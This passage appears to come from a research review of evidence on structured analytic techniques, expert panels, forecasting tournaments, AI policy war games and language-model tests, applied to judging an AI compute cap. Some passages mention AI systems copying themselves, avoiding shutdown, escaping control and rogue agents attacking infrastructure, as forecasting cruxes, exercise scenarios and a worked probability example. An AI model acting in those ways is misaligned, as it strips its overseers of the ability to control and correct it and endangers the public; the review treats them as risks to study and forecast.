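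The most favourable result for any structured technique comes from *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues, 2020), by a CREATE team at the University of Melbourne. The team compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on its SWARM platform with reports analysts produced using their organisations' normal methods and tools. On SWARM, each person drafts a report, comments on other people's drafts and rates them. The highest-rated draft becomes the basis of the group's final report. The groups also used a new technique that the team calls Contending Analyses.

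The platform reports scored 1.37 standard deviations higher on reasoning than the ordinary ones, an unusually large effect for research on judgment. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average platform report would score higher than about 91 per cent of the ordinary ones.

However, the comparison changed at least three things. Analysts on the platform worked in groups, used new software and followed a new technique, and any of these might account for the gain. Choosing the best draft could by itself raise quality a lot. Suppose ten analysts each write a report, and the group identifies and submits the best one. If quality follows a bell curve, the submitted report will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical draft, even if nobody reasoned better than usual. Real groups can't pick the best draft so reliably, but they can also improve the draft they pick by editing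 it.

To separate the causes, researchers would need groups that used only the platform, groups that used only the technique, and groups that merely wrote separate drafts and voted. An agency deciding whether to buy the whole package may not care which part works, but the drafters of a compute cap would, because they could have people write separate drafts without any software. Van Gelder and colleagues were also evaluating their own invention, and they describe the result as early support for combining crowds with structured techniques.

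Researchers have since used the platform on a question much like the compute cap, a policy choice with little precedent and no time for experiments. According to IARPA, about 100 researchers from eight Australian universities used it for three weeks in 2020 to analyse ways of relaxing social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their report, *Roadmap to Recovery*, reached the Australian health minister at the end of April. This shows that a large group can produce such an analysis quickly, but no small committee worked on the same question, so we can't tell whether the large group's analysis was better.

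### How far raters agree

When a trial uses rated reports, its results depend on the people who rate them. US intelligence agencies rate their reports against the standards of ICD 203, on a scale from "poor" (0) to "excellent" (3). Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, says that nobody had published research on the scale's reliability before his group began to study it in 2017.

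In that research, 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience of marking essays each rated the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. After two hours of practice with the scale, they worked separately for four days. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 0 when scores depend almost entirely on the rater and 1 when the raters agree perfectly.

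| Raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

A single person's rating is therefore a poor guide to what another person would say about the same report, while the average of three raters is just about usable. The pattern is roughly what statistical theory predicts when raters' errors are independent:

agreement for the average of *k* raters = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

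Here *r* is the agreement for one rater and *k* is the number of raters. With *r* = 0.37 and *k* = 3, the formula gives 0.64, close to the 0.61 observed. Dropping the item on charts and other visual information raised agreement among three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, nearly as much as doubling the number of raters would. Real reports are harder to judge than invented ones, so three raters is probably a minimum.

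Disagreement of this kind can't explain the Melbourne result, because random noise in the ratings makes a real difference between two sets of reports look smaller. A bias shared by the raters could explain part of it. The raters thought the scale encouraged box-ticking. Van Gelder gives the example of a tired rater who is supposed to judge whether a report properly separates assumptions from evidence, but checks only that it mentions assumptions. A structured technique makes a report show its assumptions and alternatives, so the report earns marks for form even when its reasoning is no better.

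The scale's items also overlap in ways that favour such reports. Considering alternatives and arguing clearly are separate items, but weighing alternatives is a large part of arguing clearly about the best explanation, so a report can earn marks twice for the same strength. Simply adding up the marks also means that a report with terrible logic can still get a high total by doing well on the other items.

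The most awkward item is "makes accurate judgments". Raters mark whether a judgment is unclear, conditional or unconditional, not whether it was right, which they usually can't know. A bold but mistaken forecast could score well on every item. In the 15-rater study, the accuracy item was almost unrelated to the rest of the scale.

Van Gelder's larger worry is that there is no independent measure of a good report to check the scale against. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, a study by his group that also used invented problems, tried to work around this by comparing the scale's ratings with the group's own experts' assessments of the same reports. The two broadly agreed, which is somewhat reassuring, but this doesn't show whether highly rated reports make better predictions. A highly rated analysis of the compute cap would be one that officials can follow and question, but they would have to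 judge separately whether to believe its forecasts.

### Training people to resist one bias

Structured analytic techniques prescribe steps for the problem at hand. An alternative is to train people once and hope they apply the lesson to problems where nobody mentions bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested this on 290 graduate business students in Paris. The students spent 80 to 100 minutes playing a detective game in which they searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tempt people to look only for evidence supporting what they already believe. After each level, the game explained the bias, told players how much of it they had shown, and gave them practice problems.

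In a separate class, the students had to decide whether a motor racing team should compete on a cold day. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The pay-offs seem to favour racing, but a student who compares two graphs can see that the engine is almost certain to fail. Nobody told the students that the case was connected to the game. Of those who had not yet played, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of those who had. Sellier and colleagues report a 29 per cent reduction, but a fall from 72.2 to 58.8 per cent is a reduction of about 19 per cent.

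The researchers did not randomise. Students picked their own training sessions, and their group depended on whether the session fell before or after the class, so more conscientious students may have signed up earlier. The trained group scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. But the difference in decisions remained after adjustment for test scores and grades. It was at least as large among students who had played within a day of the class, before or after, though that comparison involves only 50 people. In that subgroup, 50.0 per cent of the trained students raced, compared with 85.7 per cent of the untrained.

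Students who had trained more than six weeks earlier did about as well as those who had trained within the previous 11 days. The students' written reasons suggest that training worked by reducing the number of arguments they made for racing. Trained students gave an average of 1.45 such arguments, compared with 2.07 for untrained students, but they did not give reliably more arguments against racing. ACH, by contrast, is meant to make people look for contrary evidence.

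A single case can't show whether the students judged better or just became more cautious, because the right answer, withdrawing, was also the safe choice. Trained students were less confident, and although the researchers found that confidence did not account for the effect, a second case in which the team ought to race would have been a better check. Lower confidence after a premortem could also reflect caution rather than better judgment. Even with training, nearly three in five students chose to race.

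Still, unlike the ACH experiments, the trial tested people on a problem that looked nothing like their training. Both the game and the tournament course included practice questions, and the game also gave personal feedback, which a class on filling in a table may lack. An hour of practice on questions with known answers may help the planners of a compute cap more, before they meet, than an hour of instruction in a technique.

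### Getting forecasts out of structured work

Intelligence reports rarely state numerical probabilities, so someone must estimate them before the forecasts can be scored. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 reports with a prediction market on the same questions, where staff from across the US intelligence agencies traded on the outcomes. Experienced analysts who had not written the reports estimated the probabilities implied by the wording. The market was significantly more accurate than these estimates.

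The five analysts who estimated probabilities from the reports had first given their own forecasts. Mandel, in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, found that those individual forecasts were as accurate as the market's. This casts doubt on Stastny and Lehner's suggestion that the market was more accurate than the reports because it pooled many people's knowledge. Part of the reports' apparent weakness may instead come from translating their words into numbers.

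The May 2026 RAND paper by Stebbins and colleagues recommends adding forecasting to the established techniques but reports no trial of the combination, so the case for it depends on separate findings about each part. Forecasting tournaments show that a short course in probability improves forecasts, but no comparable evidence shows that a red team or a SWOT analysis improves them.

The order of the steps probably matters. If planners run a scenario exercise on the compute cap before estimating probabilities, the stories they have just written will influence their estimates. Collecting private estimates before and after the exercise, as with a premortem, would also work for scenarios and red teams, provided that people base their first estimates on comparable agreements. Scoring both sets once the questions have closed would show whether the exercise made the forecasts better or worse. This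 requires questions that close within a year or two, such as whether a named state will send a delegation to the first round of talks, because the most important forecasts about the cap may take a decade to score.

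## Expert panels, tournaments and simulations about AI policy

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which some people judged an AI policy with SWOT, ACH, a premortem or a red team while others judged the same policy without any of these techniques. Researchers have instead run expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and crisis simulations about AI. A few measured how far participants changed their minds, and some of the forecasts can now be compared with events. But most had no comparison group, so they are better evidence of what experts think than of whether a procedure helped them.

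*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) comes closer to a structured technique for this subject. It proposes an AI-powered tool that would apply the same criteria to hundreds of policies and show the trade-offs between goals. The tool is meant to make evaluations reproducible and value choices explicit, which would help officials debate a compute cap. Neither feature would make forecasts about the cap more accurate, because a tool can repeat the same mistake every time.

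### What experts want and what they expect

The simplest method is to ask experts what they recommend. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts from universities, civil society and the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The 51 who replied rated 50 statements about what those companies should do. On five practices, 98 per cent agreed at least somewhat: risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, limits on how people may use a model, and red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults).

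A regulator can learn from this which measures would meet little resistance among such experts. But none of the statements was a forecast, so no later event can show that the experts were right. Broad statements also make agreement easy, since two people can both support outside audits when one imagines a week of interviews and the other imagines full access to the model.

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may revise their own in further rounds. In a variant called the Policy Delphi, organisers try to bring out the range of opinion instead of a consensus. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi on European AI governance held in mid-2024. Of the 203 experts invited, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds.

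Their design is useful because experts rated many of the statements twice, once for how desirable the outcome was and once for how likely. Of those who answered, 86 per cent thought it desirable for robust global governance of AI, through treaties or international bodies, to exist by the end of the decade, but only 28 per cent thought it likely. Forty-eight per cent favoured severe safety restrictions on ever larger models within a few years, and 46 per cent thought them unlikely. A supporter of the compute cap who gives a single rating could easily let their view of its desirability influence their estimate of its likelihood.

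The question closest to the cap was whether the EU should proactively regulate computing power and chips. On this, 58 per cent agreed and 21 per cent disagreed, just short of the researchers' lowest threshold for consensus. Their measure of consensus adds together neighbouring answers, so it needs careful interpretation. The "high" consensus on the likelihood of severe restrictions combines 41 per cent who thought them unlikely with 41 per cent who chose the neutral answer.

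This study can't show whether taking part improved anyone's judgment. The second round asked new questions, did not give the panel the full results of the first, and included seven newcomers among its 19 respondents. The experts also gave ratings from "very unlikely" to "very likely" rather than probabilities, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and only one answered the second.

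Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public, asking for numerical forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel began with 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in the first three.

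In the April and May 2026 survey covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

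The 2050 date is easy to misread, because respondents gave it on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the probability of that at 80 per cent. Multiplying the two answers gives rough unconditional figures:

| Year | Probability of AGI by then, if it arrives this century | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% |
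| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

The panel's medians therefore imply that the chance of AGI reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. These dates are approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. Panelists forecast whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which means the question can be settled, but their answers are partly forecasts of colleagues' opinions.

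By repeating questions, the institute can measure how panellists' forecasts change. Panellists had forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among those who answered both times, the average rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Nobody will know until 2040 whether the later forecasts were more accurate.

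### Long arguments and small changes of mind

If discussion improves judgment, careful argument between people who strongly disagree should move at least one side. The institute tested this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity. The domain experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

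The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project that brought opponents into closer contact. In April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 worked on the project for eight weeks. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were domain experts referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

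| Median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Many participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the obstacle to agreement.

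The two groups also agreed on more than the table shows. Both gave about a 90 per cent probability that AI will exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans around 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this around 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The median probability of severe harm from AI in the next thousand years, counting a large fall in human wellbeing as severe harm, was 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent in the concerned group.

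The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would be expected to close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the two groups, or 5 per cent. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about research on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power.

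Looking for cruxes imposes a useful discipline that the four techniques lack, because a coherent person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later:

estimate now = P(crux happens) × estimate if it does + P(crux does not happen) × estimate if it does not

Suppose a drafter gives the compute cap a 0.30 chance of lasting ten years, and thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the leading states will accept trial inspections by 2028. If she would raise her estimate for the cap to 0.50 after trial inspections, she must be willing to lower it to about 0.17 without them. She can check this today, and if she would raise the estimate but never lower it, her estimates are incoherent.

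The lack of convergence doesn't prove that the collaboration failed, because if one side was roughly right to begin with, a compromise would have made it less accurate. But a committee on the compute cap shouldn't assume that a few more meetings will settle a disagreement of this kind. The organisers also chose participants because they disagreed, and had no control group of opponents who skipped the exercise.

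### How the near-term forecasts fared

Some of the tournament's short-range questions have now closed, and in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute scored the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions with known outcomes. Four of these were about AI. Three covered its scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general academic knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and the fourth covered a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened.

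| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on all four questions about it, and the people with the best general forecasting record underestimated it most. Those people also mostly gave the lowest estimates of long-run danger from AI. Their errors don't show that people who rated the danger higher were right, because short-run accuracy across all 38 questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. The two groups were about equally accurate overall.

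The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, as in the tournaments on politics. But individual forecasters did worse than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, and the median did not clearly beat the trend formula. Aggregation can't remove an error that everyone shares, as happened on the AI questions. Drafters can't correct for this error by assuming that all technology will advance faster than forecast, because the same participants were far too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured.

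More recent forecasts have also lagged behind AI progress. In the survey of April and May 2026, panellists predicted what METR's "time horizon" for the best AI would be at the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The best AI's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

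The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that, in another of the panel's surveys, the median expert expected a score of 33 per cent on a coding benchmark by 2030, and that a model reached this score soon after the survey closed. In a separate study of biological risk, the institute found that AI had crossed one critical threshold in early 2025, which most of the experts had not expected until 2030.

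These cases are not a random sample, since surprises get more attention than forecasts that were roughly right. Most longer-range forecasts have also not yet resolved. Prieto (2023) reports in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that 69 of the 111 questions on AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 had clear answers by June 2023.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters' predictions of when AGI will arrive. They mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Each change may have been a reasonable response to news, but the reversals are a reason to distrust the date from any single survey.

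The drafters of the compute cap have to guess what a model trained just below the limit will be able to do in several years. Experts have tended to guess too low, so a limit based on their median forecast would probably allow models more dangerous than the drafters intended. The drafters would do better to extend current trends first, then ask experts for reasons to depart from them.

### What players learn from simulations

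Simulations let researchers observe the decisions people make in an imagined future crisis. In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and elsewhere, players act for governments and AI companies as the technology advances. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games. They emphasise how races between developers destabilise the simulated world and players form international agreements that then come under strain.

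The evidence for what players learned comes from the facilitators' recollections. The organisers had no comparison group and described a survey of players as forthcoming. They had also deliberately set a fast pace of AI progress, so a player who came away more convinced that AI will advance quickly may only have picked up an assumption built into the game. The game's web page, CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, describes surveys before and after play, which would be an improvement. But these would show only that players changed their minds, not that the game was the reason, unless similar people who spent the time on something else answered the same surveys.

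RAND has run the largest programme. Its two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises usually have ten to sixteen players, who often act as the US president's senior security advisers. Girven, who works on the programme, reported 52 sessions on nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four of these sessions in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. The four sessions had 50 players in all, 33 of whom were analysts rather than current or former officials.

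The players first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attacker was unknown. After recommending a response, they were told that a week had passed and that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Their preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed, and the two options were incompatible. If it was China, they favoured an assertive response that would deter it from acting elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks.

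A group listing options on paper could easily miss such a conflict, so this is a real gain. Players also identified measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Players in a similar game about the compute cap might find that the inspectors' most natural response to a suspected breach would drive the suspect state out of the agreement.

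But the report's leading finding, that the government needs to identify attackers quickly, comes partly from a script that withheld the attacker's identity. The notetakers were also looking for issues, capabilities and plans that players wanted, so every session was likely to produce a list of them. Smith and colleagues reasonably defend the games as a way to explore a problem whose structure nobody yet understands, but they did not measure whether players' judgments were more accurate afterwards.

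Repeating a scenario with new players shows whether they react the same way, but not whether the scenario is likely. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises with 119 participants on the misuse of AI to create biological threats. If all ten groups had asked for the same vaccine plan, that would be strong evidence about how informed people respond to the briefing, but not about the odds of an AI-designed pandemic, because every group had to accept one as its starting point.

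After two hours of deciding what to do about rogue AI agents, though, players can picture them easily and may raise their probability estimates, as Tetlock's experts did after working through scenarios. Each detail added to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable. Suppose an AI system has a 0.2 chance of escaping control within some period, an escaped system has a 0.3 chance of spreading worldwide, and one that spreads has a 0.5 chance of attacking infrastructure. The probability of all three is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, compared with 0.2 for escape alone.

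In *Shaping Opinion* (2026), 38.4 per cent of the main group changed their preferred approach to governing AI after watching AI models debate for 25 minutes. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), short readings did not significantly change the beliefs of people with a background in machine learning. The difference in format may explain the different results, but the studies also used different people and questions. A 25-minute debate can't contain much new evidence about which policy works, and a method that changes so many minds so quickly could change them in either direction.

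RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members facing criminals who exploited a government-backed AI model. In the second turn, a rival model appeared that anyone could download and run, and the government lost the leverage it had in the first turn. That scenario is a useful test for any policy that relies on supervising a few developers, as the compute cap does.

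Scenario workshops are open to the same doubt as games. The main finding of the workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AI more capable than humans within five years. Preparing can be wise even if that future is improbable. But people who agree to attend a workshop on such scenarios probably already thought them worth preparing for.

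RAND has enough sessions to cheaply test whether participants learn from them. It could randomly assign some groups to play a scenario and others to read and discuss the same facts, then ask all of them for recommendations and for probabilities on questions that will be resolved within a year.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

To choose a policy, officials need to know what would happen with and without it. The closest a large panel has come to estimating this is a three-round Delphi study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and each expert rated the risks in their own field. The experts estimated the probability, under two scenarios, of catastrophic harm by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

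| Risk | Business as usual | "Pragmatic mitigations" |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The second scenario assumed only that organisations and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have anchored the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different packages of policies. One may have assumed a compute cap and another nothing stronger than voluntary testing, so the fall from 21.5 to 12 per cent is not an estimate of any particular policy's effect.

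The levels look high as well. Experts gave at least 10 per cent to 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, and at least 5 per cent to the rest. Adding up probabilities gives the expected number of events, whether or not the events are independent:

18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1

The panel's answers therefore imply that we should expect at least two of the 24 kinds of risk to cause a catastrophe within five years. The answers could still be consistent, since one disaster could count under several headings and different experts rated different risks. Saeri and colleagues also caution against combining the figures into a probability that at least one catastrophe occurs. Still, the high total is what we would expect if judging each risk separately had inflated the probabilities, as it did for the analysts in the four-tribe task.

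In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by 2050. The panel gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, will come by 2031. Together these figures imply about a 16 per cent chance of any such event by 2031, which is lower than the Delphi's figure for dangerous capabilities alone. Part of the gap may arise because the Delphi averaged its answers and counted harms such as the collapse of democracy.

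The same survey asked for forecasts under different speeds of AI progress. The median expert gave a 1 per cent chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is slow, and a 5 per cent chance if it is rapid. A pilot by METR (2025) and the institute similarly asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would predict after various hypothetical findings about AI speeding up AI research. Governments don't directly choose these conditions, so the forecasts help more with planning than with choosing a policy.

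Forecasts that are conditional on a policy are hard to score. Suppose a forecaster says that the risk of a disaster within ten years is 3 per cent with a compute cap and 6 per cent without it. Researchers can score only the forecast for the option governments choose, so they can never score the difference between the two, which is the reason for asking. A forecaster who expects governments to reject a proposal can also claim any benefit for it without risking her record.

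Averaging over many proposals would help, but few are adopted, and those are unusual. Governments are more likely to accept a cap when they are frightened, which is also when the danger is greatest. In the invented example below, the cap halves the risk whatever happens.

| | Alarming future | Calm future |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this future | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability that governments adopt the cap | 0.8 | 0.1 |
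| Probability of disaster with the cap | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Probability of disaster without the cap | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The cap comes into force with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. A perfectly informed forecaster would then report:

risk if the cap is adopted = (0.16 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.01) / 0.24 = 0.07

risk if it is not = (0.04 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.02) / 0.76 ≈ 0.03

Both forecasts are correct, but an official who compared them would wrongly conclude that the cap more than doubles the danger. Organisers can avoid this by asking what would happen if governments adopted the cap through a process unrelated to the level of danger, such as a lottery. This is closer to what the official needs to know, but the answer is even harder to check because no government will decide by lottery.

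People can also dispute whether a policy counts as adopted. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because the company had already released the models. A forecast about the cap would need to specify in advance whether an unenforced treaty between two states would count.

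In June 2026, Abaluck's *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* suggested giving forecasting models read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the probability of events such as a biological disaster if the developer deployed its system, and a high estimate would trigger regulation. This would let regulators act before harm occurs, but if they blocked every deployment with an estimate above 5 per cent, they could check only the lower estimates against outcomes. If a model gave 20 per cent to systems whose true risk was 0.2 per cent, regulators would block them all and never observe the error. Regulators could reduce this problem by also scoring the models on questions that can be answered whether or not the system is deployed, such as what the developer's next safety test will find.

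## Tests in which language models apply the techniques

An expert can judge a proposal for the first time only once, so researchers cannot compare her unaided judgment with the one she would have reached using a technique. They can make this comparison with a language model, because they can start it afresh and give it the same case with and without the technique thousands of times. But a model's errors may differ from human ones, so these tests are most informative about what happens when a person has a model apply the technique.

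### Twelve techniques and fifteen models

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Before the Action*. They collected 988 finished documents, including accident reports, accounts of computer failures and scientific papers. AI agents rewrote each one to keep the facts and leave out the conclusions. Fifteen models then read the facts and proposed hypotheses, with evidence for each.

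Each model was tested in two ways. In one, it answered immediately. In the other, it first chose techniques from a library of twelve, including ACH, the premortem and devil's advocacy, and used the results of each technique in the next. Another model then compared the answers in pairs and picked the better one in each pair based on how well the facts supported each hypothesis and how many distinct explanations the answer covered. These comparisons gave each entry a rating, as in chess, and about 345 points separated the best entry from the worst.

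The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published ratings, show the change separately for each type of case. The 625 scientific cases called for a single hypothesis, while the 363 investigations, which dealt with accidents, computer failures and company finances, allowed several.

| Model | Rating without techniques | Change with techniques | Change on scientific cases | Change on investigations |
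|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1645 | +7 | +4 | +11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1643 | −58 | −101 | −15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1623 | +6 | −11 | +24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1578 | +19 | −34 | +72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1578 | +9 | −12 | +29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1537 | −44 | −54 | −34 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 1511 | 0 | −18 | +18 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1502 | +3 | −31 | +36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1488 | −39 | −69 | −10 |
| GLM-5 | 1474 | +7 | −7 | +22 |
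| GPT-5.4 mini | 1435 | +26 | +10 | +42 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1433 | −5 | −40 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1405 | +6 | −12 | +24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1358 | −28 | −35 | −21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1308 | +88 | +33 | +144 |

Nine ratings rose, six fell (Qwen's by less than half a point), and the average change was almost zero. How well a model did without the techniques did not predict whether its rating would rise. Stronger models have come out since, and these figures don't show how the techniques would affect them.

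The results for each type of case are more informative than the overall average. The techniques lowered 12 of the 15 ratings on the scientific cases, by 25 points on average, and raised 11 of the 15 on the investigations, also by 25 points. The library comes from a handbook for intelligence analysts, whose work is mostly investigation. But the two groups of cases also differ in subject and source, so the number of hypotheses may not explain the difference in results.

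Because each model picked its own techniques, the test can't show what ACH or the premortem did by itself. Some models worked out many explanations while using the techniques but submitted only a few of them, which is one way a procedure can backfire. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty, 2026) reports a similar result from a small pilot with GPT-4, an old model. Given ten documents about a fictional terrorist plot, the model covered 10 of the 15 hypotheses in the answer key in response to one open request and 3 when it followed a prescribed series of steps, although it found more of the relevant facts with the steps.

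Zhong and colleagues measured how good the hypotheses looked, and the result depended on the scoring method. They included hypotheses drawn from the experts' own documents as an anonymous competitor, which ranked eighth of 31 when the judge compared answers in pairs but first when the same judge gave marks out of five. Human experts ranked the models in nearly the same order as the judge in finance, but much less so in biomedicine. No one checked whether the hypotheses were true. A later test could do so for accidents by comparing hypotheses with the probable causes that investigators publish.

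### Prompts scored against events

Forecasts can be scored against known outcomes, so they don't need a judge. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models from 2024 a set of 100 yes-or-no questions that closed after the models' training data ended. One prompt only asked for a probability. Another 37 prompts added or changed an instruction, and several resemble the techniques.

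| Added instruction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in "yes" | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Hold a premortem | −0.008 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 |
| Reason with Bayes' rule | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

In the first study's main analysis, only the two harmful effects were too large to be chance, though a simpler analysis found reliable gains from the two prompts about similar cases. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so the premortem's effect, if real, is tiny. A second study tested a prompt that combined base rates, pros and cons, and a two-sided premortem, in which the model explained why the event had happened and then why it had not. This prompt improved the score by 0.009, which could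 also be chance.

The Bayesian prompt failed even though Bayes' rule is the obvious way to fix ACH's scoring. With that prompt, the average forecast was 20 percentage points from 50 per cent, compared with 13 for the plain prompt, and scoring penalises bold forecasts heavily when they are wrong. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models copied the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning. The Bayesian procedure that Karvetski and colleagues tested on people also failed. Newer models may apply the rule better.

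As with the British analysts, adjusting the probabilities afterwards looks more reliable than telling the forecaster how to reason. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a method that reconciles ten separate runs of the same question. It cut the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, and three repetitions gave nearly the same gain. The best instruction in the table achieved about the same improvement, though on different questions and with different models.

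None of this is a reason to trust a model's probability for a new kind of policy. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested six models without internet access on questions from prediction markets, and the best did only slightly better than always predicting the base rate. A new policy such as a compute cap has no agreed base rate to use instead.

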